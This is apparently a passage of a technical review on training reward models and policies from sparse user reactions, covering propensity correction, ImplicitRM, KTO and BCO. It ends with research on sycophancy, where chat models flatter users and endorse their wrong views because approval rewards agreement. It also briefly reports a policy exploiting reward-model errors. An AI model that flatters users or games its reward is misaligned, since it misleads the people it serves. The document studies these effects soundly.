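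Saito and colleagues tested the weighted loss on film ratings from which they had constructed known exposure and relevance probabilities. It beat the simple method at every level of exposure bias. With mild bias, it did almost as well as a model trained on the true relevance labels. Its advantage over the simple method was small when bias was severe, because some of the weights were very large.

They then tested the method on the Yahoo radio data, in which listeners had also rated randomly chosen songs. The propensities were unknown, so they guessed them from popularity, using the square root of a song's clicks divided by the most popular song's clicks. A song with a hundredth as many clicks as the most popular one got a propensity of 0.1. The method beat both weighted and exposure matrix factorization on almost every measure, for example by 20.4% on one measure of ranking quality.

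That guess would do little for a chat assistant. If a kind of response draws reactions at rate $p$, dividing its average by something proportional to $\sqrt p$ leaves an average proportional to $\sqrt p$, so the order stays the same and the farewell would still score higher than the museum answer. The gaps between popular and rare items do shrink, which can help a recommender work out what a particular listener likes.

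### Where propensities come from

A recommender can know its propensities because it decides what to show. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) assumes that the service records each interaction along with the probability of recommending that item. Services can also show some items at random and fit a propensity model to the results, an approach covered in the survey *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023). But another survey, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), called finding proper propensities an open problem for selection and exposure bias, and noted that existing methods usually assume someone supplies them.

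This correction is harder for chat assistants because the user has already seen the response, and the missing factor is her willingness to press a heart or copy a paragraph, which the developer cannot assign at random. A developer could make the heart more prominent for randomly chosen users and measure how much this raises the reaction rate. But that would not show how willingness to react differs between a farewell and a fact about opening hours, unless the design required an answer.

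Wrong propensities lead straight back to wrong scores. If the developer uses $\hat e$ where the truth is $e$, the estimated satisfaction rate is

$$\mu\cdot\frac{e}{\hat e}.$$

Guessing a propensity of 2% for both museum answers gives an estimated satisfaction rate of 40% for the terse one and 90% for the farewell. Bekker and colleagues add that guessing too low tends to do more harm than guessing too high. If the true satisfaction rate is 90%, a guess 20% below the true propensity gives an estimate of 112%. Because this exceeds 100%, the score rises without limit, as it can when the class prior is set too high.

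*Doubly robust* estimation, which grew out of work by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao in 1994, protects against some of these errors. It starts from a prediction $m_i$ of each user's satisfaction and uses the observed ratings only to correct the prediction:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i+\frac{o_i}{q_i}\,(s_i-m_i)\right],$$

where $o_i=1$ if the user gave a rating and $q_i$ is the chance that she would. The result is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 users are satisfied and everyone has a 2% chance of rating, so there are 140 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. The developer predicts 60% satisfaction. Among the rated responses the errors add up to $140\times0.4-60\times0.6=20$, each counts 50 times, and the correction is 1,000 users, or 10 percentage points. If the prediction had been 70% to begin with, the errors would have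 summed to zero, and any guess at the propensity would have given 70%.

Without a thumbs-down button, this protection is lost because the 60 negative errors are no longer in the data. Even when the prediction and the propensity are both correct, the remaining errors add up to $140\times0.3=42$, and the estimate comes out at 91%. The method needs some ratings from dissatisfied people, which a heart button doesn't collect.

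### How ImplicitRM works

ImplicitRM, a correction for reward models by Wang, Yang and colleagues, doesn't require known propensities, because it is designed to learn them from the same log as the satisfaction rates.

A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers. Two small networks take this list as input. One estimates the satisfaction rate $\hat\mu$ and will serve as the reward model, and the other estimates the propensity $\hat e$. As in the router example, a silence can arise in any of three situations, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each.

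If the networks currently estimate a satisfaction rate of 0.6 and a propensity of 0.2 for a silent record, the chance of an approval was $0.6\times0.2=0.12$, so the chance of silence was 0.88.

| Hidden situation | Chance beforehand | Chance given silence |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, but doesn't react | $0.6\times0.8=0.48$ | $0.48/0.88=0.55$ |
| Dissatisfied, would have reacted to a good response | $0.4\times0.2=0.08$ | $0.08/0.88=0.09$ |
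| Dissatisfied, wouldn't have reacted anyway | $0.4\times0.8=0.32$ | $0.32/0.88=0.36$ |

The silence has lowered the estimate that this user was satisfied only from 60% to 55%.

These probabilities then become labels. For the satisfaction network, the record counts as a positive example with weight 0.55 and as a negative one with weight 0.45. The propensity network gets the same record as a would-be reaction with weight 0.09 and as a non-reaction with weight 0.91. An approval counts as fully positive for both. Writing $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the two positive weights, the losses are

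$$\mathcal L_{\text{sat}}=-\frac1n\sum_i\big[u_i\log\hat\mu_i+(1-u_i)\log(1-\hat\mu_i)\big],$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{prop}}=-\frac1n\sum_i\big[v_i\log\hat e_i+(1-v_i)\log(1-\hat e_i)\big].$$

Training holds the weights fixed while it takes one step on each loss, then recomputes them from the new estimates, and repeats.

This is a version of expectation–maximization, a standard way to fit models with hidden variables. Bekker and colleagues had published a closely related method in 2018. They train their propensity model by weighting each silence by the chance that the user was satisfied and, more importantly, they give it fewer features than the satisfaction model.

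### What the tests measured

Wang and colleagues used three public data sets with complete labels. HelpSteer has helpfulness scores for about 37,000 responses, UltraFeedback has GPT-4's overall scores for responses to about 64,000 prompts, and PKU-SafeRLHF has harm ratings for more than 30,000 dialogues. They called the better half of each data set "positive", simulated a log in which only some positives were marked, and compared the trained models' scores with the true labels. The table gives $R^2$ for this comparison.

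| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Clamped positive-unlabeled loss | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The weighting and doubly robust methods did badly partly because they had to treat missing feedback as a negative rating. The best competing method on each data set, always one built for missing or noisy labels, came within 0.03 to 0.05 of ImplicitRM. A couple of the published error figures don't fit the $R^2$ printed beside them. On HelpSteer, for example, an $R^2$ of 0.31 implies a root-mean-square error of about 0.39, not the reported 0.29. Differences of a few hundredths probably shouldn't count for much.

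ImplicitRM's lead over the simple method held up with five other language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The lead was largest when reactions were rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap in $R^2$ was about 0.65 when 10% of the positives were marked and 0.1 when 90% were. Hearts on Meta AI are about a hundred times rarer than the rarest reactions in the test.

However, the simulation left out the problem that distinguishes ImplicitRM from ordinary positive-unlabeled learning. According to the appendix, the simulated user acted with probability $0.5^{\,1-s}$, which is 1 for every satisfied user and one half for every dissatisfied one. The propensity to act therefore varied only with satisfaction, and no feedback is recorded from a dissatisfied user whether she acts or not. The random hiding of approvals described earlier added no differences between responses.

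A good part of the gain in $R^2$ could therefore come from better calibration. In the earlier idealized example, where 10% of satisfied users react, the simple method ranked responses perfectly but had an $R^2$ of −0.62. A method that learned nothing about propensity and just split the reaction rate evenly between its two factors would score the good responses at $\sqrt{0.1}=0.32$, for an $R^2$ of 0.06. That is a gain of 0.68, about the size of the one reported, with no change in ranking, because taking a square root preserves order.

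The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. One variant assumed that no silent users were satisfied, and the other froze the propensity network. One scored 0.24, 0.45 and 0.68 on the three data sets, and the other scored 0.22, 0.39 and 0.65. The text and the table label the two variants in opposite ways, so a reader can't be sure which scores belong to which variant.

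If no silent user can be satisfied, every silence has a positive weight of zero, and the reward model's loss becomes the simple method's cross-entropy. Yet both variants beat the simple method by at least 0.25 on UltraFeedback, where the full method's lead was 0.37. About two thirds of that lead must therefore come from something else, perhaps the tuning, when training stopped, or the backbone that the two networks share.

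The results for trained policies are harder to attribute to calibration. Wang and colleagues used the reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF to train two policies, then had another language model judge whether the policies' replies to harmful requests were safe.

| Policy and benchmark | Simple method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 84% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, StrongReject | 90% | 97% |
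| Qwen2.5 7B, WildGuardMix | 77% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B, HarmBench | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen3 4B, StrongReject | 92% | 99% |
| Qwen3 4B, WildGuardMix | 81% | 90% |

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares four responses to the same prompt and ordinarily divides their rewards by their spread, so making all the scores ten times too small hardly affects training. The better results therefore suggest that ImplicitRM also ordered the responses better. A plausible reason is that its soft labels keep a network from memorizing thousands of false zeros. However, the judge counted any refusal as safe, so a policy that refused everything would have scored 100%. "Positive" also meant harmless here, whereas a real user who asks for help with malware is satisfied when she gets it. Perfectly correcting for the times she leaves no feedback would teach the reward model to reward such help.

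### Is it unbiased?

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's loss equals the ideal loss on average if the estimated group probabilities are the true ones. But anyone who knew the true probabilities would already know each response's satisfaction rate, which the reward model is supposed to learn. The theorem doesn't show whether training moves wrong initial estimates toward the true probabilities.

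A log gives only the product $\mu e$. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, put it bluntly: recovering the satisfaction rate from the product alone is "clearly impossible in general". ImplicitRM's updates show this in action. Suppose some kind of response draws reactions at rate $p$ and the networks can fit it exactly. After one full round the satisfaction estimate becomes

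$$\hat\mu_{\text{new}}=p+(1-p)\,\frac{\hat\mu(1-\hat e)}{1-\hat\mu\hat e}.$$

If $\hat\mu\hat e=p$, this reduces to $\hat\mu_{\text{new}}=\hat\mu$, and the propensity estimate also stays the same. Every pair of estimates whose product is $p$ is therefore a fixed point. For a reaction rate of 12%, training can settle equally well at 60% satisfaction and 20% propensity, 20% and 60%, 30% and 40%, or 100% and 12%.

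The solution that training reaches depends on the starting estimates. The update multiplies $1-\hat\mu$ and $1-\hat e$ by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. If both networks start at 50%, their estimates stay equal and finish at $\sqrt p$. The terse museum answer then gets 8.9% and the farewell gets 13.4%, which is still the wrong order.

Nothing in the appendix would make training favor the true split over the others. The two networks have the same backbone and layer sizes, and their losses are symmetric, so swapping the names "satisfaction" and "propensity" would not change the training. Real networks can't fit every kind of response separately, and some splits will be easier to learn than others, but there is no reason to expect the easier split to be the true one. If the validation data used for tuning had true labels, tuning may have selected runs that happened to split well,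 but a developer who has only a log has no such labels.

Bekker and colleagues had warned about a related problem. A loss that fills in missing labels from the model's own estimates is a biased estimate of the true loss, and it falls to zero if the model predicts that everyone is satisfied. Holding the weights fixed during each step, as ImplicitRM does, keeps training from moving directly to that solution, but it is still one of the points where training can settle.

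### When the two factors can be separated

Researchers call positives *selected at random* if the propensity can vary but depends only on features in the data. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. The propensity may also depend on something missing from the data, such as whether the user was in a hurry. Modeling is then impossible until that variable is added, according to *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024).

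Even when all the features are recorded, the developer has to restrict how the propensity depends on them. Bekker and colleagues require it to depend on fewer features than satisfaction does. The data then divide into groups within which the propensity is constant, and each group becomes an ordinary positive-unlabeled problem. Each group still needs an assumption that fixes its class prior, for example that some kind of response in the group satisfies everyone. In Bekker and colleagues' experiments, allowing for uneven labeling in this way improved the classifiers even when the labeling mechanism was unknown.

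For reward models, the correction is useful only if it lets the propensity depend on some, but not all, features of the response as well as on the prompt. If the propensity depends only on the prompt, the groups are topics, and the method can estimate that people react to recipes more than to comforting messages. That difference doesn't mislead the policy, because the propensity is the same for every response to a given prompt.

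Suppose a developer assumes that the propensity depends only on tone and that the best kind of response in each tone satisfies everyone. The true propensities are 1% for terse responses and 3% for warm ones.

| Response | Reaction rate | True satisfaction | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, accurate | 0.80% | 80% | 100% |
| Terse, vague | 0.50% | 50% | 63% |
| Warm, accurate | 2.55% | 85% | 100% |
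| Warm, vague | 1.80% | 60% | 71% |

The accurate terse answer now scores higher than the vague warm one, as it should. But the two accurate answers score the same, because under the assumption, the whole difference between them comes from propensity. If users do prefer some warmth, this reward model won't learn that preference.

Furmańczyk and colleagues instead restrict the shape of the two functions. They assume that satisfaction and propensity are both logistic curves, each with its own coefficients on the same features. They prove that the product then determines the two curves, but not which one is satisfaction and which is propensity. To tell them apart, they assume that the satisfaction curve has the larger coefficients in total. It is far from obvious that this holds in chat, where a farewell or a joke might affect whether people react much more than whether they are pleased.

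Rare reactions weaken the result further. Suppose three kinds of response satisfy 90%, 50% and 10% of users, and 0.1% of satisfied users leave a heart. The reaction rates are 0.09%, 0.05% and 0.01%. The same rates arise if the three satisfy 10%, 50% and 90% of users, and satisfied users' propensities to leave a heart are 0.9%, 0.1% and 0.011%. This second account reverses the order of satisfaction, but its propensities follow a logistic curve so closely that ruling it out would take an enormous log. A neural network isn't restricted to logistic curves, so it could fit either account perfectly.

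### Other reward models built from user feedback

Several other groups published reward models trained on user feedback in 2026. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, shares several authors with ImplicitRM and uses clicks, copies and upvotes. It combines a loss that allows for mistaken feedback with inverse-propensity weights, which correct for users reacting most to responses they feel strongly about. The weights depend on how likely a user is to react to each response, so the method still needs a way to estimate that probability.

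In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) use only conversations with clear feedback. They extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and trained a model to predict satisfaction on an ordered scale. In their tests, the model matched or beat conventional reward models, and it improved as the feedback came from more users. Leaving out silent conversations avoids millions of false zeros, but the people who give clear feedback may differ from those who don't.

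*CleanRM* (2026) comes closest to supplying the missing information. It lets the rate of wrong labels vary from response to response and calibrates those rates with a small set of reliable labels, which it acknowledges can be expensive to get. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, which treats reward modeling as a problem of cause and effect, also recommends targeted interventions because observational data have inherent limits. Honest judgments from just 100 readers of each museum answer would very probably put the two in the right order, which no number of hearts can do without further assumptions.

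## Training a policy directly on unequal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down

A developer who collects both thumbs-up and thumbs-down can skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the ratings. Thumbs-up usually outnumber thumbs-down, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give each kind of rating.

### The reward implied by a policy

The training objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution $\pi^*$. Solving it for the reward gives

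$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Apart from this constant, a response's reward depends only on how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model was. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, compares two responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. With a single response it doesn't, and the method needs a reference point to separate high rewards from low ones.

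### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh and colleagues' method, KTO, defines the implied reward as

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If training triples a response's probability, its reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The reference point $z_0$ is the average reward of the responses the policy itself would write, which equals its KL divergence from the starting model. With $u=\beta(r_\theta-z_0)$, the losses for good and bad examples are

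$$\ell_{\text{good}}=\lambda_D\,(1-\sigma(u)),\qquad \ell_{\text{bad}}=\lambda_U\,\sigma(u).$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ (for "desirable" and "undesirable") set how much each kind of example counts.

Generating new responses to compute the reference point $z_0$ would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. A policy that makes all text resembling the liked responses more probable also raises $z_0$, so it gains little. Removing the reference point lowered a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

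KTO takes its name from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. In their experiments with gambles, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO's two weights could reproduce this loss aversion, but both are 1 by default.

Because of the shape of the loss, an example's influence on the policy is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which is 0.25 at $u=0$ but only 0.018 at $u=4$ or $u=-4$. A liked response that the policy has made very unlikely therefore has almost no influence. This is useful if the user pressed the wrong button, but it is a drawback if the response was good and hard to learn. A version with a logarithmic loss, which gives such examples a large influence, scored only 42.5% on GSM8K.

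### Weights for a scarce class

For a log with $n_D$ good and $n_U$ bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac32.$$

With 900 thumbs-up, 100 thumbs-down and $\lambda_D=1$, this puts $\lambda_U$ between 6 and 9. They found the range by experiment and suggest going beyond it, here to a $\lambda_U$ above 9, when avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic replies.

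The weights also decide which responses training encourages. If a share $q$ of the ratings for some response are thumbs-up, its expected loss is

$$\lambda_D\,q\,(1-\sigma(u))+\lambda_U\,(1-q)\,\sigma(u).$$

This is linear in $\sigma(u)$, so with the reference point held fixed, training pushes the response's probability up if $q>\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$ and down if $q$ is lower.

| $\lambda_U$, with $\lambda_D=1$ | Thumbs-down's share of the total weight | Thumbs-up share a response needs |
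|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 10% | 50% |
| 6 | 40% | 86% |
| 9 | 50% | 90% |

A response with 80% thumbs-up is well below this log's average of 90%, but the default weights would still encourage it. A $\lambda_U$ of 6 or 9 would discourage it.

At $\lambda_U=9$, the required share equals the average share in the log. This corrects for the imbalance between thumbs-up and thumbs-down if satisfied users react at the same rate $e$ to every response, and dissatisfied users at the same rate $d$. The ratio of $e$ to $d$ then cancels, as it did with a log-odds reward, and training encourages exactly those responses that satisfy more users than average, however rarely people press thumbs-down.

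Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, reach the same balance without choosing weights. They label good responses $+\tfrac12$ and bad ones $-\tfrac12$, then subtract the average label. In this log the average is 0.4, so each thumbs-up counts $+0.1$ and each thumbs-down $-0.9$, which again gives a thumbs-down nine times the weight of a thumbs-up, in the opposite direction.

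A large weight on thumbs-down also magnifies the effect of mistaken ones. Crowdworkers disagreed with 21% of the dislikes that early visitors gave the smaller BlenderBot 3. At that rate, 21 of the 100 thumbs-down would be wrong, and at $\lambda_U=9$ they would have as much weight as 189 thumbs-up.

### Tests with most of one class missing

To test KTO on imbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single responses and labeled the winners good and the losers bad. Even after they discarded 90% of the good examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO on the rest beat one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. Guo and colleagues got comparable results from balanced data and from data with 100 bad examples for every good one.

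Both results concern data with few thumbs-up, whereas a typical product collects few thumbs-down. Ethayarajh and colleagues report in an appendix that a weighted ratio of 4 to 3 in favor of good examples worked best on three data sets, whichever class was smaller, but that equal weight worked best on a fourth, UltraFeedback.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapted KTO to a model that fills in a whole text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. The paper tested imbalance in both directions by discarding examples from each class in turn, adjusting the weights so that the two classes always counted equally. Discarding good examples hurt performance much more than discarding bad ones, which is encouraging for developers whose logs are mostly thumbs-up. But the bad examples that remained were a random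 sample of all the bad ones, whereas users don't choose at random which bad responses to mark thumbs-down.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that a bad label carries more information than a good one because it rules out a region of responses, while a good label only weakly identifies a single good response. It cites KTO's loss-averse weighting in support. However, KTO's default weights are equal and its recommended range of weights favors good examples, so KTO is poor evidence for the claim.

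The labels in these experiments were also tidier than a product's log because they came from splitting preference pairs. To check that KTO didn't depend on pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a model on only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. This model beat the reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO on all the pairs, but the margins of error (about 4 points each) overlap. *Humanline* (2025), a later study of KTO and related methods, also splits pairs to get single responses.

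Some later comparisons were less favorable to KTO. Richemond and colleagues replaced KTO's batch-wide reference point with a second model that learns a baseline for each prompt, so that a thumbs-up counts for less on a prompt where almost any answer gets one. Their method beat KTO on UltraFeedback, though they tested only small models and acknowledged that the evidence is limited.

### When likes and dislikes come from different prompts

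An assistant that writes well but codes badly will collect thumbs-up mostly on writing and thumbs-down mostly on code. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses this mismatch with BCO, a method that trains a classifier to tell good responses from bad ones. The classifier's log-odds are the policy's implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

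They first show why this should work at all. For a good response with reward $r_w$ and a bad one with reward $r_l$, multiplying out gives

$$(1+e^{-r_w})(1+e^{r_l})=1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}+e^{-r_w}+e^{r_l}.$$

The logarithm of the left side is the classifier's cross-entropy on the two responses. Without the last two terms, the logarithm of the right side would be the DPO loss. The cross-entropy is therefore always larger than the DPO loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

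BCO tightens the cross-entropy upper bound on the DPO loss by subtracting a reference point $\delta$ from both rewards, halfway between the average reward of the good responses and that of the bad ones. For example, if the good response has reward $r_w=3$ and the bad one has $r_l=1$, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the cross-entropy is 1.36. Subtracting $\delta=2$ reduces the cross-entropy to 0.63 without changing the DPO loss.

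The argument assumes that the good and bad responses answer the same prompts. When they don't, BCO weights each thumbs-down by how common its prompt is among the thumbs-up relative to the thumbs-down. If writing makes up 80% of the thumbs-up and 20% of the thumbs-down, and code makes up the rest, a thumbs-down on writing gets a weight of 4 and a thumbs-down on code gets a weight of 1/4. The weighted thumbs-down then have the same mix of topics as the thumbs-up, so the policy can't lower its loss just by treating code as bad.

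A small classifier estimates these weights from the prompts. Its odds equal the correct weights only if the two classes are the same size. With 900 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, the odds would be nine times too large, and the developer would have to divide them by nine.

Jung and colleagues tested the matching by taking most of the good examples from one set of tasks and most of the bad ones from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both a good and a bad response, KTO and BCO without matching made the model worse than its starting point on the tasks that supplied mostly bad examples, while full BCO improved it. In a simulation of user feedback that counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, KTO did not improve a 1.6-billion-parameter model on two of three data sets. On the third, the win rate against GPT-3.5's answers was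 12.2% for the plain classifier, 13.8% with the reference point, 14.8% with matching and 16.2% with both.

By design, matching gives the least weight to complaints about code, although code is where this assistant most needs to improve. Jung and colleagues also tried reweighting the thumbs-up to match the thumbs-down, which gave the best results on one data set but did worse than no matching on another. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the later conference version, reports results on par with DPO on paired data and tests BCO on five-point ratings of answers to real users' queries.

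Both KTO and BCO assume that bad labels are correct. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, tested both methods where this assumption often fails. They adapted models to individual writers by treating the writer's own texts as good examples and other people's as bad, although much of what other people write would suit the writer too. On product reviews, KTO scored 0.298 and BCO 0.315 for word overlap with the writer's real texts, both below ordinary fine-tuning on the writer's own texts (0.319). Treating the other people's texts as unlabeled and adding the clamped positive-unlabeled loss to BCO raised its score to 0.353.

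They also found that the reference point in standard BCO drifts toward the larger class because it is the average of all the rewards in a batch. For example, if 90 good responses have a reward of 1 and 10 bad ones have a reward of −1, the reference point is 0.8, and each good response has about three times as much influence on the policy as each bad one. Averaging the classes separately puts the reference point at 0 and gives each response equal influence.

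A developer could apply the same correction to a feedback log by treating responses that received no feedback as the unlabeled texts. This would again require a class prior and equal reaction propensities.

### Learning from only likes or only dislikes

A heart button supplies no bad examples at all. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derive one objective that also covers this case:

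$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on good examples, not the class prior. With $\alpha=1$, the first term is ordinary fine-tuning on approved responses, which is stable even without the KL term. When Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train on good examples alone with $\beta=0.01$, the model averaged 29.6 on six benchmarks, close to the 29.7 for fine-tuning.

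With $\alpha=0$, the policy learns only what to avoid. It can gain without limit by making a bad response less likely, and the data don't show what to write instead. The KL term guides the policy toward responses that the starting model would have written by penalizing it for dropping them. In the derivation, this term's weight is one divided by the share of the starting model's responses that are bad.

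Suppose the starting model answers a prompt clearly 50% of the time, gives a rambling answer 30% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and users dislike only the wrong answer. The weight is then $1/0.2=5$.

| Response | Starting model | Dislikes alone, one possible result | Dislikes with the KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Rambling | 30% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Wrong | 20% | 0% | 0% |
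| Gibberish | almost 0% | 100% | almost 0% |

The KL term makes the policy drop the wrong answer and keep the others in their original proportions. Without it, a policy that writes only gibberish would do just as well on the training objective.

The right weight depends on the true failure rate, which is higher than the logged rate when dislikes are missing. Suppose users mark only a tenth of the wrong answers and the developer takes the failure rate to be 2%. The weight then becomes 50, and the wrong answer's share falls only from 20% to 18%.

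In practice, Abdolmaleki and colleagues use one weight for all prompts. On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid walk, training on bad examples alone could quickly collapse without the KL term, and it needed a $\beta$ above 1. They found a similar threshold when training the language model Gemma 2B.

Bad examples helped most when the data contained many failures. On a robot block-stacking task, a policy that imitated all 140,000 recorded attempts earned a reward of 24. Adding good labels for part of the data raised this to 26, adding bad labels raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. The researchers acknowledge that they built the data set to make this effect strong.

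Gemma learned faster from both kinds of label than from either alone. The labels came from a reward model that ranked four responses to each prompt. The policy trained on both kinds was also the quickest to exploit the reward model's errors, and its win rate with an independent judge fell partway through training.

### What the weights cannot change

Balanced weights put responses on the correct side of the average only if $e/d$ is the same for all of them. In the earlier programming example, the code satisfied more users than the general advice but had a lower approval share (37% against 67%). If each answer goes to 1,000 people, the log contains 24 thumbs-up and 29 thumbs-down for the two answers combined, and balanced weights set the threshold at a 45% approval share. KTO then discourages the code and encourages the advice. Other weights move the threshold, but no threshold encourages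 the code and discourages the advice. BCO's matching doesn't help either, because both answers respond to the same prompt.

The weights also don't correct for the greater influence of people who rate often. KTO and BCO discard unrated responses. Abdolmaleki and colleagues' KL term can use them, but it only keeps the policy close to the starting model's behavior, including failures that nobody marked.

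The weights also don't depend on why someone pressed the button. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer that is wrong, KTO treats it like any other good example. Researchers have used KTO to train chat models on simulated users' approval to study the effects.

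## Why approval favors agreement, and how training amplifies it

Even if a developer could correct perfectly for missing reactions and knew exactly what share of users each response had satisfied, a policy trained on this record would learn to please people, and people often like to hear that they are right. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to affirm the user's stated or implied view even when that conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. It led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update to ChatGPT. How far approval pushes a model toward sycophancy depends on how much people favor agreement and how much training magnifies that preference.

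### Agreement in preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 choices from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic data set in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a logistic regression predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

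The same team then tested cases where the two conflict. They collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two answers to a user who believed one of them. One answer corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed, and was unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked it from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers mostly chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

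Those models are now old, and counting agreement is a flawed measure of sycophancy because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. A language model judged whether the claim in each prompt was valid and how strongly each response endorsed it, using data from hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena visitors compare two models and vote, while Community Alignment annotators in five countries choose among four responses.

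The table shows how often the chosen response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| Prompts | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a claim | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

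In all three data sets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from prompts where agreeing was appropriate. In Community Alignment, the pull toward agreement is already close to zero, although *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can remove it. But Arena voters favored agreement most strongly on moral and personal claims that the grader judged to be wrong.

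If most users in a data set are right, agreeing with them is usually deserved, but a reward model trained on that data may learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, though they examined the choices without training a reward model on them.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Personal advice is harder to check than a fact. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments on such advice with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behavior or agreed with the forum.

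In the third experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with a model for eight turns. Half of the conditions used a sycophantic model, and the other half used a model that disapproved of what the participant had done. The sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

All participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points.

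| | Imagined dispute, varied style | Imagined dispute, varied source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
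| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

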